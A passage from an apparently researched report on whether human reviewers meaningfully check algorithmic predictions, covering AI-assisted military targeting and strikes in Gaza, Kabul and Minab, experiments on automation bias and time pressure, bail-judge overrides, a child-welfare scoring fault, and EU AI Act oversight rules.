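A separate system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the people on the list and signalled when they entered their family homes. According to B., the army treated a man on the list as a target from the moment he got home. The officers said people were easier to find at home than anywhere else. But when the system signalled that a man was home, his family was probably with him.

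Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. On several occasions it allowed more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. B. said that the army still reviewed each strike for likely harm to civilians. But with a fixed limit, the reviewer mainly has to decide whether the expected number of deaths is within it, and can avoid asking whether killing this particular man is worth that many lives. The officers also said that the software for estimating how many people were in a house was inaccurate. The IDF denies that it assesses civilian harm by category.

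These earlier decisions may have caused far more deaths than the hurried 20-second review on which some critics concentrate. If each of 100 strikes on homes killed the marked man and five civilians, a 10% error rate would mean that 90 militants and 510 civilians died, counting the ten wrongly marked men. A perfect identity check would prevent ten strikes and save 60 of those civilians. The other 450 would still die, because they were at home with a man whom the army had identified correctly. The figure of five civilian deaths per strike is invented, but any similar number gives much the same result.

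The reviewer's approval could also go out of date. The officers said bombs sometimes hit a house when the target wasn't there, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was home. This could happen even if an officer had correctly confirmed the day before that the target was a man.

### Eight hours over Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US troops and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul's airport. In one 36-hour period after the bombing, American commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, according to U.S. Central Command (2021). One recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla.

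On the morning of 29 August, the military had as many as six drones watching a compound that it linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52, and analysts then followed it around the city. At 4:51 in the afternoon, it pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a missile hit the car two minutes later.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer who worked for an American aid group. The missile killed him, two other men and seven children. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes 66 pages of a military investigation that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. The pages show how analysts interpreted an ordinary working day as preparation for an attack.

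| What the analysts saw | How they interpreted it | What was probably happening |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at the suspected compound | Contact with ISIS-K | Ahmadi was collecting a laptop from his boss's home |
| Several stops around the city | An "erratic route" to avoid surveillance | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| Men carefully loading the boot | Explosives | They were loading water canisters |

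A computer bag contributed to the error in Kabul. The airport bomber had used one, and when analysts saw a similar bag change hands, "it wasn't lost on people", the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, told reporters.

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His full report is classified, but the summary, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the strike to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and reports no violation of law. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. Automation bias can have the same effect when the belief comes from a machine, but here the belief came from intelligence reports.

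Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Said thought the intelligence was probably sound, and that the mistake was to conclude that it referred to that house and the car the analysts had followed. The next day's attack suggests the warning was roughly right. Militants fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 metres from the suspected compound, using a vehicle that Times journalists identified as a white Toyota.

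Watching for longer can make this kind of error worse, because each extra hour of video gives analysts more ambiguous behavior to misread. Suppose the odds that the Corolla carried a bomb were one to 20 when it left the compound. Analysts then see five ambiguous things, such as a heavy box or a detour, and treat each as twice as likely if the driver is a bomber as if he is an aid worker. Their estimate rises to odds of 32 to 20, or a 62% chance. But if aid workers carry boxes and make detours just as often as bombers do, the chance is still below 5%.

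General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said at a briefing that this was "not a rushed strike", but also that there had been no time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning the routine of the people being watched. Both statements were true, since the analysts had eight hours of video but nothing to compare it with. If they had watched Ahmadi on the previous few working days, his commute would probably have looked routine.

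### What the strike team could have learned

The Corolla was at a building that housed the office of Ahmadi's employer, Nutrition and Education International, for about three and a half hours that day. The military says it learned this only afterwards. Knowing who used the building could have changed how the analysts interpreted the whole day, though it's unclear whether anyone tried to find out or could have done so in time.

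One person told the military's investigators that new intelligence before the strike indicated the airport attack would not happen until the next day. If so, waiting was less dangerous than the team had believed. The team feared losing the car, which was reasonable so soon after the bombing. But the car was parked in a courtyard under drone surveillance, and a few more minutes of watching might have shown who else was there.

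A CIA drone outside the military's control showed children, possibly in the car, moments before the missile hit. The military's own video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but the strike team "100% did not pick up on the child", Said told reporters, according to CBS News.

Haste probably explains this error much better than it explains the mistaken view of Ahmadi. The analysts had watched the car for eight hours, but the missile struck two minutes after the car entered the courtyard, so the length of the surveillance is a poor measure of how well they checked for children. Within 20 minutes of the strike, analysts reported possible civilian casualties. Within about three hours, others with more time and a different question to answer had gone through the same footage frame by frame and concluded that three children had died.

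The teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat. Said recommended better information sharing, better checks for civilians and a procedure to reduce confirmation bias. The public summary doesn't describe that procedure. It could assign an analyst to find the best innocent explanation for everything the target does, and let the analyst delay the strike if that explanation fits the video as well as the hostile one.

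Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises Said's recommendations as modest and notes that he confined them to self-defence strikes against imminent threats. The criticism seems fair, because analysts can also bring a mistaken belief to planned strikes, even though those allow more time.

### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

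The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Military Times reports that it used Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the known details come from officials who spoke to journalists. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, summarises what they told Bloomberg. An intelligence analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The available reporting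 doesn't establish that software chose the school by itself, and the head of Central Command, Brad Cooper, says humans kept final authority over what to attack.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the human analysts who compiled the target list over many years. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because people left a wrong entry in the database and a faster process meant there was less time to find it.

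Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they would usually have asked for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. But without that comparison, Albergotti's sources said, they had little reason to suspect anything. It would be better to run the comparison on every target and have people investigate the differences.

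An ordinary internet search might also have been enough, since the school had its own website. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. The search would have been quick, but nobody seems to have doubted the target enough to try it. As at Kenwood, somebody had already found the error, but the correction didn't reach the people who acted.

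According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, several reviews of the building led to no correction. American doctrine also includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior official said skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

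The pace of the campaign isn't enough to determine how carefully anyone reviewed a particular target, because the public accounts don't include the number of reviewers. If one team had 48 hours to review 1,000 targets, it would have less than three minutes for each. Twenty teams splitting the work would have almost an hour for each.

### Whether approval amounts to control

In September 2026, witnesses told a human rights commission of the US Congress that a person can approve a strike without having real control over it, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a system's recommendation. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators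 be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. But much of the witnesses' concern was about software that only recommends a target and formally leaves the decision to a person.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that policymakers should also ask whether anybody can audit a system's decisions afterwards. Such audits would help with both Lavender and Minab, where outsiders still can't establish what the reviewers saw. A useful record would include the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the time spent on it and any reason for rejecting a target.

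Two months later, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and two colleagues set out the basic questions that lawmakers should still ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026, *Questions for Congress*).

There is also no evidence that the technology makes strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced early versions of Maven in Somalia, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The rise alone doesn't prove that AI was responsible, since the number and type of strikes also affect how many civilians die.

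After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon had begun to build the means to investigate such questions. In 2022 it announced a plan to reduce civilian harm, which included measures against confirmation bias and a centre for analysis and training. In May 2026 its inspector general reported that programme staff had left or been reassigned, that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and that the senior committee overseeing the work had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the commission that the military now has limited ability to find out whether AI is contributing to wrongful strikes on civilians.

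## Experiments on people who decide with a machine's prediction

The record of an arrest or a strike rarely shows what the reviewer would have decided with more time, or without seeing the machine's prediction. Experimenters can change one condition at a time and measure the effect, though usually with volunteers whose mistakes harm no one. Most of the relevant experiments date from before 2025, and in March 2026 Gaube and colleagues still described the conditions for effective human oversight as "yet to be understood".

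### Ability and willingness

A reviewer may approve too many false alerts because she can't tell them from true ones, or because she would rather approve a doubtful alert than reject it. Researchers can measure these two causes separately with signal detection theory.

Suppose every alert leaves her with an impression of how threatening it looks. True alerts tend to leave stronger impressions than false ones, but the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). It measures how well she can tell the groups apart, and it is zero if she can only guess. She passes every alert whose impression is stronger than some cut-off, and where that cut-off lies reflects how willing she is to pass alerts.

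The formula is d′ = z(share of true alerts passed) − z(share of false alerts passed), where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84, 20% gives −0.84 and 95% gives 1.64. The careful reviewer in the invented city, who passed 95% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, has a d′ of about 2.5. The hurried reviewer, who passed 95% of true alerts and 80% of false ones, has a d′ of about 0.8.

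| Reviewer | True alerts passed | False alerts passed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Careful, but told to pass anything doubtful | over 99.9% | 80% | 2.5 |
| Hurried | 95% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Hurried, but told to be strict | 48% | 20% | 0.8 |

A manager who noticed only that the hurried reviewer was passing 800 false alerts might tell him to be stricter. With his present ability, he could get down to 200 only by also rejecting about half of the real targets. He needs better evidence, better training or more time. Instructions are enough for a reviewer who can already see the difference and passes doubtful alerts anyway, perhaps because she fears blame. (The volunteers who matched faces after seeing someone else's verdict changed in willingness, while their ability stayed the same.)

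An agency can't calculate d′ from false alerts alone, and some deployments produce hardly any true ones. It could slip old alerts with known answers into the reviewers' queue, provided none of them could reach a responder.

### A minute for each patient

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied time pressure using logic puzzles. Volunteers recruited online played doctors treating sick aliens. They had to work out the best medicine from each alien's symptoms and set of rules. An AI assistant recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one the other 20%.

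In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with a clock that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle. Some got no advice from the AI, some saw its advice along with the puzzle, some had to answer before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, and others got a random mixture of the three. In the table, accuracy includes half a point for each second-best medicine. "Mistakes copied" is how often people chose the same medicine as the AI when it hadn't recommended the best one.

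| Help given | Accuracy, no timer → timer | Mistakes copied, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | – | 86 → 44 |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 |
| Random mixture | 73% → 73% | 50% → 44% | 76 → 54 |

The timer made people who saw the advice first more likely to copy the AI's mistakes. The rate rose from 41% to 59%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. But their accuracy hardly fell, while the accuracy of people without any help fell by 15 percentage points. Relying on the assistant was a reasonable way to handle the time limit, because its advice was right more often than not and half of its mistakes were mild.

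A reviewer of rare events gets much worse advice. In the invented city, about eleven alerts in twelve are false. If reviewers there copied mistakes at the same rates as the alien doctors, the timer would raise the number of false alerts they passed from about 410 to about 590. These figures are only an illustration, because real reviewers might grow more sceptical after a few hundred false alerts.

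The smaller experiment, with 159 people, gave a less clear result. Everyone alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. They copied mistakes 56% of the time with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had already worked with the timer kept working quickly after it was removed, which would make the two conditions more alike. If reviewers do the same, an office that hurries them during busy periods may find that they still rush when there is less work.

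In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) studied people who gave an initial answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having less time to study the problem beforehand varied by task.

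Under time pressure, people may keep whichever answer they started with, whether the machine's or their own, because they need time to find a reason to change it. Swaroop and colleagues' results fit this explanation only in part, since the timer also seemed to slightly increase copying among people who answered before seeing the machine's answer.

A long queue can rush reviewers in the same way, even without a clock on the screen. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the system marked badly. This approach is sensible, but it works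 only if reviewers know where the system is weak.

### Random advice about a missile

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, removed time pressure but left people with poor evidence. They told volunteers they were in a simulated drone war in which mistakes could kill children. Volunteers saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to remember which symbol it had carried.

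After the volunteer answered, a robot gave its own opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible, and it agreed or disagreed with the volunteer at random. The volunteer then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
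| Reversed the decision about firing after it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their first answer about 98% of the time. The larger experiment mostly repeated the earlier result with a more varied group. The robot's appearance, whether human or like a camera on a stand, made little difference.

The online volunteers ended up doing worse than a coin toss because they were usually right and the robot's answers differed from theirs at random. Someone who is right 65% of the time is wrong in only 35% of the cases where such a robot gives a different answer, so changing their answer helps only in those cases.

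Following the robot would have been sensible if it had been good at the task. With 80% accuracy, for example, it would have been right in about two-thirds of its disagreements with these volunteers. The volunteers thought it was good and rated it well above themselves, but nobody had given them evidence for that, and they never learned which answers were correct.

Participants could take as long as they liked over each decision, but this didn't help because the symbol was no longer on the screen. A ShotSpotter reviewer, by contrast, can replay the audio clip.

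The most worrying result is that volunteers in the laboratory who reversed their answers after the robot disagreed were no more confident afterwards. They had been about 49% confident in their first answer and were 48% confident in the new one, while those who kept their first answer had been 66% confident in it. Many of those who switched then acted on the new answer, although they could have withdrawn without firing. A commander who saw only the final decisions would see that the person and the robot agreed, but not that the person was unsure.

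Volunteers were somewhat less willing to change their minds about civilians than about enemies, so the stakes mattered to them. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military targeting. Trained analysts with a file to consult should have more reason to keep to their own judgment.

People may be more sceptical of a machine's advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant said, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants whom the robot advised described following it blindly, although people can follow advice more than they realise. They may also trust a machine more to identify people than to make moral judgements. A targeting system mostly relies on trust in its identifications. When it identifies a man as a militant, the reviewer may treat that as a fact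 rather than as advice.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

A reviewer who disagrees with a machine's prediction may be wrong. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in a 2019 experiment that people who could see risk scores still made less accurate predictions than the scores alone. The participants also used the scores in ways that widened racial disparities.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges had to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, the legal term for missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and recommended detaining those who scored 6. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

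Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so it is hard to tell whether an override was right. Angelova and colleagues used the fact that cases were assigned to judges more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and those defendants' later behavior gives an estimate for everyone at that level. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look bad just for releasing more people.

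For every 1,000 people the judges released, on average about 24 more missed court or were arrested than if the algorithm had chosen the same number to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, so police arrest practices probably don't explain them.

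The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They were about as experienced as their colleagues and had similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race.

The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable fall in misconduct. In signal detection terms, they became less willing to release people without getting better at telling who was risky.

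Results may differ in other courts. In a randomised trial of another pretrial tool, its advice didn't make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, but the tool alone would have made less accurate decisions than the judges did.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, interprets this research pessimistically and concludes that people can't reliably do the job that oversight policies give them. He wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of review works before they use the algorithm. Even someone more hopeful about reviewers could reasonably support this requirement.

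### The fault in Allegheny County

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from an accident. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the staff who decided which calls to its child-welfare hotline to investigate a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk to the children involved. If the score for a child's risk of being placed outside the home reached 18, the screen labelled investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

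For some time, the tool's database lookups sometimes wrongly returned zero, so staff saw incorrect scores. Most of the errors were small, but some were large. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and checked what staff had done.

Staff investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls displayed with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the calls they investigated whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other calls they investigated.

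The 57% is less impressive than it first looks, because staff investigated about 45% of all calls, and the wrongly labelled ones should have had lower scores than the calls that deserved the label. The label may have pushed staff into investigating some families they would otherwise have left alone. Staff partly resisted the mistake, but De-Arteaga and colleagues can't say how much it affected their decisions, because nobody had staff screen the same calls without the label.

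The evidence on low scores is stronger. When the tool showed too low a score for calls that should have carried the mandatory label, staff investigated them about as often as those shown with the correct score, even when the error was more than 12 points. The hotline staff could see a family's history in the county's records, while the Spanish police who accepted Lobna Hemid's low score relied heavily on one interview.

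### Why reviewers succeeded in one place and failed in another

The Allegheny staff had information the score didn't reflect, which a reviewer needs to be useful. They heard the call, and they could open the same records the tool had misread. They had done the job for years without a score, so they knew how to read a file. People hired after the tool arrived might not have noticed as much.

But the bail judges also had reports with details the algorithm did not use, including the exact charges, where the defendant lived and whether a court officer thought him dangerous. Most judges used these details badly, for example by giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will return to court. Information the algorithm lacks helps only if it is relevant and the reviewer knows how much weight to give it.

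The machines also made different kinds of errors. The Allegheny County tool used incorrect facts, which a person could discover by checking. The bail algorithm used correct facts but inevitably made some poor forecasts, and a judge can't tell from a correct file which low-risk defendant will be arrested next month.

De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether staff noticed scores that the tool had miscalculated, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges could beat a properly calculated score. The same person could do well by one measure and badly by the other. Allegheny's staff also declined to investigate many calls that were correctly labeled mandatory, and De-Arteaga's study doesn't show that those overrides were wise.

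Most errors in face matching and gun detection are closer to those in Allegheny, and reviewers need no special talent to weigh a fact such as Angela Lipps's bank records. So there is a better case for letting reviewers overrule an identification than a forecast, at least when they can point to a fact that contradicts the identification.

The bail study suggests that it would be hard to give the power of override only to people who use it well. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases for each judge, but still found most individual estimates too imprecise to show reliably how good a particular judge was. A police force would have far fewer confirmed outcomes for each reviewer.

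### Showing how sure the machine is

The simplest way to keep people doubting a system's predictions is to show them how uncertain those predictions are. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research that found people respond to what they hear about a system's accuracy. But a general warning seems to have little effect. Holbrook's robot told all participants that it could be wrong, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed with them.

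A number attached to each case should help more, if people understand it. The 90% on the Kenwood alert and the 85% in Jalil Richardson's case were both easy to mistake for the chance that the system was right. A screen could instead show that eight of the last 100 alerts like this one were correct. The agency would have to record outcomes for long enough to calculate that figure, and a reviewer who reads "eight in 100" all day may be slow to react to a correct alert.

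A recommendation hides uncertainty that a score would show. In the bail study, the share of defendants released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the algorithm's advice switched from release to detention. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) explains that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

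Albright thinks the recommendations may have made some decisions less risky for the judge. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice has an excuse if it goes wrong. An officer who stops a man on a system's advice would have the same excuse. Showing her only the score would make her answer for the choice, though her choices might get worse if she is like most of the bail judges.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

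When timed, volunteers in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment copied 44% of the AI's mistakes if they had to answer before seeing its advice, compared with 59% if they saw the advice first. Answering first also took them 14 seconds longer per puzzle. The same delay on each of the 1,090 alerts in the invented city would add about four hours to roughly twelve hours of work.

Their accuracy was only slightly higher, at 76% against 74%. People who have committed to an answer may ignore good advice as well as bad. This matters less when most of a system's alerts are false, because its reviewers have more bad advice to resist.

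Answering first helped some people more than others. People who often copied the machine's mistakes in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard puzzles under the timer, answering first raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%. The others were about as accurate either way, but took longer when they answered first. This analysis was exploratory and used only part of the data, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, an agency could use test alerts to find the reviewers who copy mistakes, and ask only them to answer first.

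Holbrook's volunteers all answered before seeing the machine's prediction, then mostly gave way to it. Answering first did not protect them, but it left a record of what they had thought. Their first answers were more accurate than their final ones, and every change of mind marked a case that deserved another look. An agency could send those cases to a second person who hasn't seen either answer. Asking the first person to choose again, as Holbrook did, discards a disagreement that might be useful.

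### Making people wait

A pause is meant to slow people down, and ten seconds for each alert in the invented city adds up to three hours. The delay can be worthwhile if it gets people to look at evidence they would have skipped. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which more time made people less inclined to stick with the AI's answer.

They also cite a study of people labelling medical notes, who spent longer on the cases the AI had got wrong but were still less accurate on them. The labellers may have sensed a problem they couldn't solve. Holbrook's volunteers had unlimited time but nothing to look at. If Cao and colleagues are right, extra time after the machine's answer appears can make people more likely to accept it. A pause is therefore more promising before the answer appears, and reviewers should have something to do during it, such as opening a second camera.

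Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend deliberately adding points of friction for people who supervise AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop reading what they approve. The paper is a position paper with no new experiment, but its warning also applies to pauses, because someone who has to wait ten seconds before each of several hundred alerts will soon stop paying attention during the wait.

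### Letting the machine abstain

A system can also withhold uncertain predictions. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting reoffending, in which people did better when they saw the AI's recommendation only in cases where the AI was more likely than they were to be right.

People may trust a machine's advice more when they receive it less often. In the alien experiment, volunteers without a timer copied more of the AI's mistakes when they received advice only some of the time than when they always received it. With the timer running, this difference disappeared, probably because the volunteers were already relying on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues withheld the advice at random, so the volunteers had no good reason to trust it more. If a system withholds advice only when its predictions are uncertain, the advice it does give deserves more trust, but people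 could still trust it too much.

When a system withholds advice on hard cases, it also leaves them to people who may be short of time. Without any advice, the alien doctors were only 51% accurate under the timer. An agency would need to give reviewers extra time for those cases and make sure that nobody treats the absence of an alert as an all-clear.

Allegheny County's tool already withheld its score for 7.5% of calls because it had too little information about them. That rule couldn't catch the fault, because a lookup that wrongly returns zero appears to have found information. If the tool had been able to treat those zeros as missing, it might have withheld the score, and staff would have had only the records, which were correct.

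## European rules on human review

Allegheny County's staff caught many of their tool's mistakes because they could open the family's records and were free to disagree with the score. The European Union's AI Act is meant to make conditions like these compulsory. It is more specific than most laws about what a reviewer must be able to do. Its main duties for police and border systems won't apply until December 2027, but the EU already requires human review in air-passenger screening, and figures from that scheme give an early idea of what such a rule achieves.

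### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that police and border agencies use. The Act exempts purely military systems, so it wouldn't cover one like Lavender. The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, lists five abilities that the system must give its reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

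| What the reviewer must be able to do | What this could mean for a school's gun detector |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot malfunctions | Knowing that it often flags harmless objects, and noticing when a camera fails |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that the label "gun" can make a dark shape look like one |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a 90% rating is not a 90% chance of a gun |
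| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Being free to cancel the alert |
| Stop the system safely | Being able to switch it off without leaving the school unprotected |

The list is sensible, but a reviewer may still fail to do what the supplier has enabled her to do. Awareness of automation bias is the clearest example. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people had received training and explicit instructions to check the machine's output.

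Help with interpretation can also make review worse. In some of the studies Green cites, explanations led people to trust a system's recommendations more, even wrong ones. An explanation is probably most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check. A reviewer who reads "Same name, no date of birth available" can see what is missing, but a list of matching facial features mostly gives her reasons to agree.

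A reviewer may also hesitate to override the system. The EDPS notes that operators may fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

At Kenwood, the reviewers did reverse the alert, and police still came. Article 14 covers the people assigned to oversee the system and doesn't mention a dispatcher who hears about a cancelled alert from someone else. Regulators could reasonably conclude that a reviewer is able to reverse an alert only if everyone who might act on it learns of the cancellation. Under that reading, Kenwood would have needed a better way to tell people than a text message.

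### Two people for one face

The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this is because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person.

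How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether she makes the same mistakes as the first. In the invented city, the careful reviewer passed on about 200 of the 1,000 false alerts, and 30% of the people she passed on were real targets. If a second reviewer were just as careful and her mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the pair would pass on 40 false alerts and 81 true ones, so about two in three of the people they passed on would be real targets.

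But if half of the false matches fool every reviewer, as in the earlier example, a second reviewer would only reduce the number of false alerts that pass review from 600 to 520. The share of real targets among the alerts that pass would rise by about one percentage point. Giving the second reviewer a different photograph of the wanted person would probably help more than showing her the same two images.

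The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government could therefore exempt its police, whose mistakes can put people in jail, while a private company would still need two reviewers.

There is a case for an exemption when a wanted person is walking past a camera and will be gone in a minute. An officer can ask the person for identification, which is a better check than a second look at the screen. The case is much weaker for a database search. The detectives who arrested Angela Lipps had weeks to find a second reviewer. A government could exempt street cameras without exempting searches like theirs.

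### Profiles and facts

The Act bans some forecasts no matter how carefully a person reviews them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* quotes the ban on using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

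"Solely" refers here to what the forecast is based on, so adding a reviewer who approves the forecast doesn't obviously make it legal. The forecast must also be based on facts about a crime, such as a witness having seen the man with the stolen goods.

Chicago's later scores would probably have fallen under the ban. They estimated who would be involved in a shooting from people's ages, arrests and past injuries, and weren't tied to any particular crime. A drug arrest in 2014 isn't directly linked to a shooting that may happen in 2018, though a police force might argue that the arrest is an objective fact and not part of a profile.

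VioGén is a harder case because it starts from an attack that a woman has reported but forecasts one that hasn't happened. The exception seems to be about crimes already committed or in progress. VioGén's defenders have a better argument based on the word "solely", since the questionnaire asks about specific threats and injuries. They could also argue that a fixed formula isn't AI as the Act defines it.

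The ban covers forecasts about people, so police may still predict which streets will have burglaries. As in Chicago, an officer may then treat someone on one of those streets as more suspicious.

### What applies now

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators rushed the law through so that it would take effect before 2 August, when the high-risk duties were due to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those covered by the two-person rule.

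| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Human review of passenger-data matches | Already |
| Limits on solely automated decisions under data protection law | Already |
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14, including the two-person rule | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |

The delay is 16 months. An agency that installs a face recognition or risk-scoring system before it ends won't yet have to meet Article 14, though it would be sensible to buy a system that does. The Omnibus also weakened a duty that affects reviewers. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, organisations must still promote knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure a specific level of it.

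Sources disagree about when authorities could begin to enforce the ban on crime prediction. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025 and says that, a year after the Act's bans took effect, nobody had announced any enforcement. A 2026 report by the European Commission gives August 2026 and says that countries were still choosing the responsible authorities. Both dates have passed, but some police forces probably haven't checked their software.

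### Clearing four flagged passengers in five

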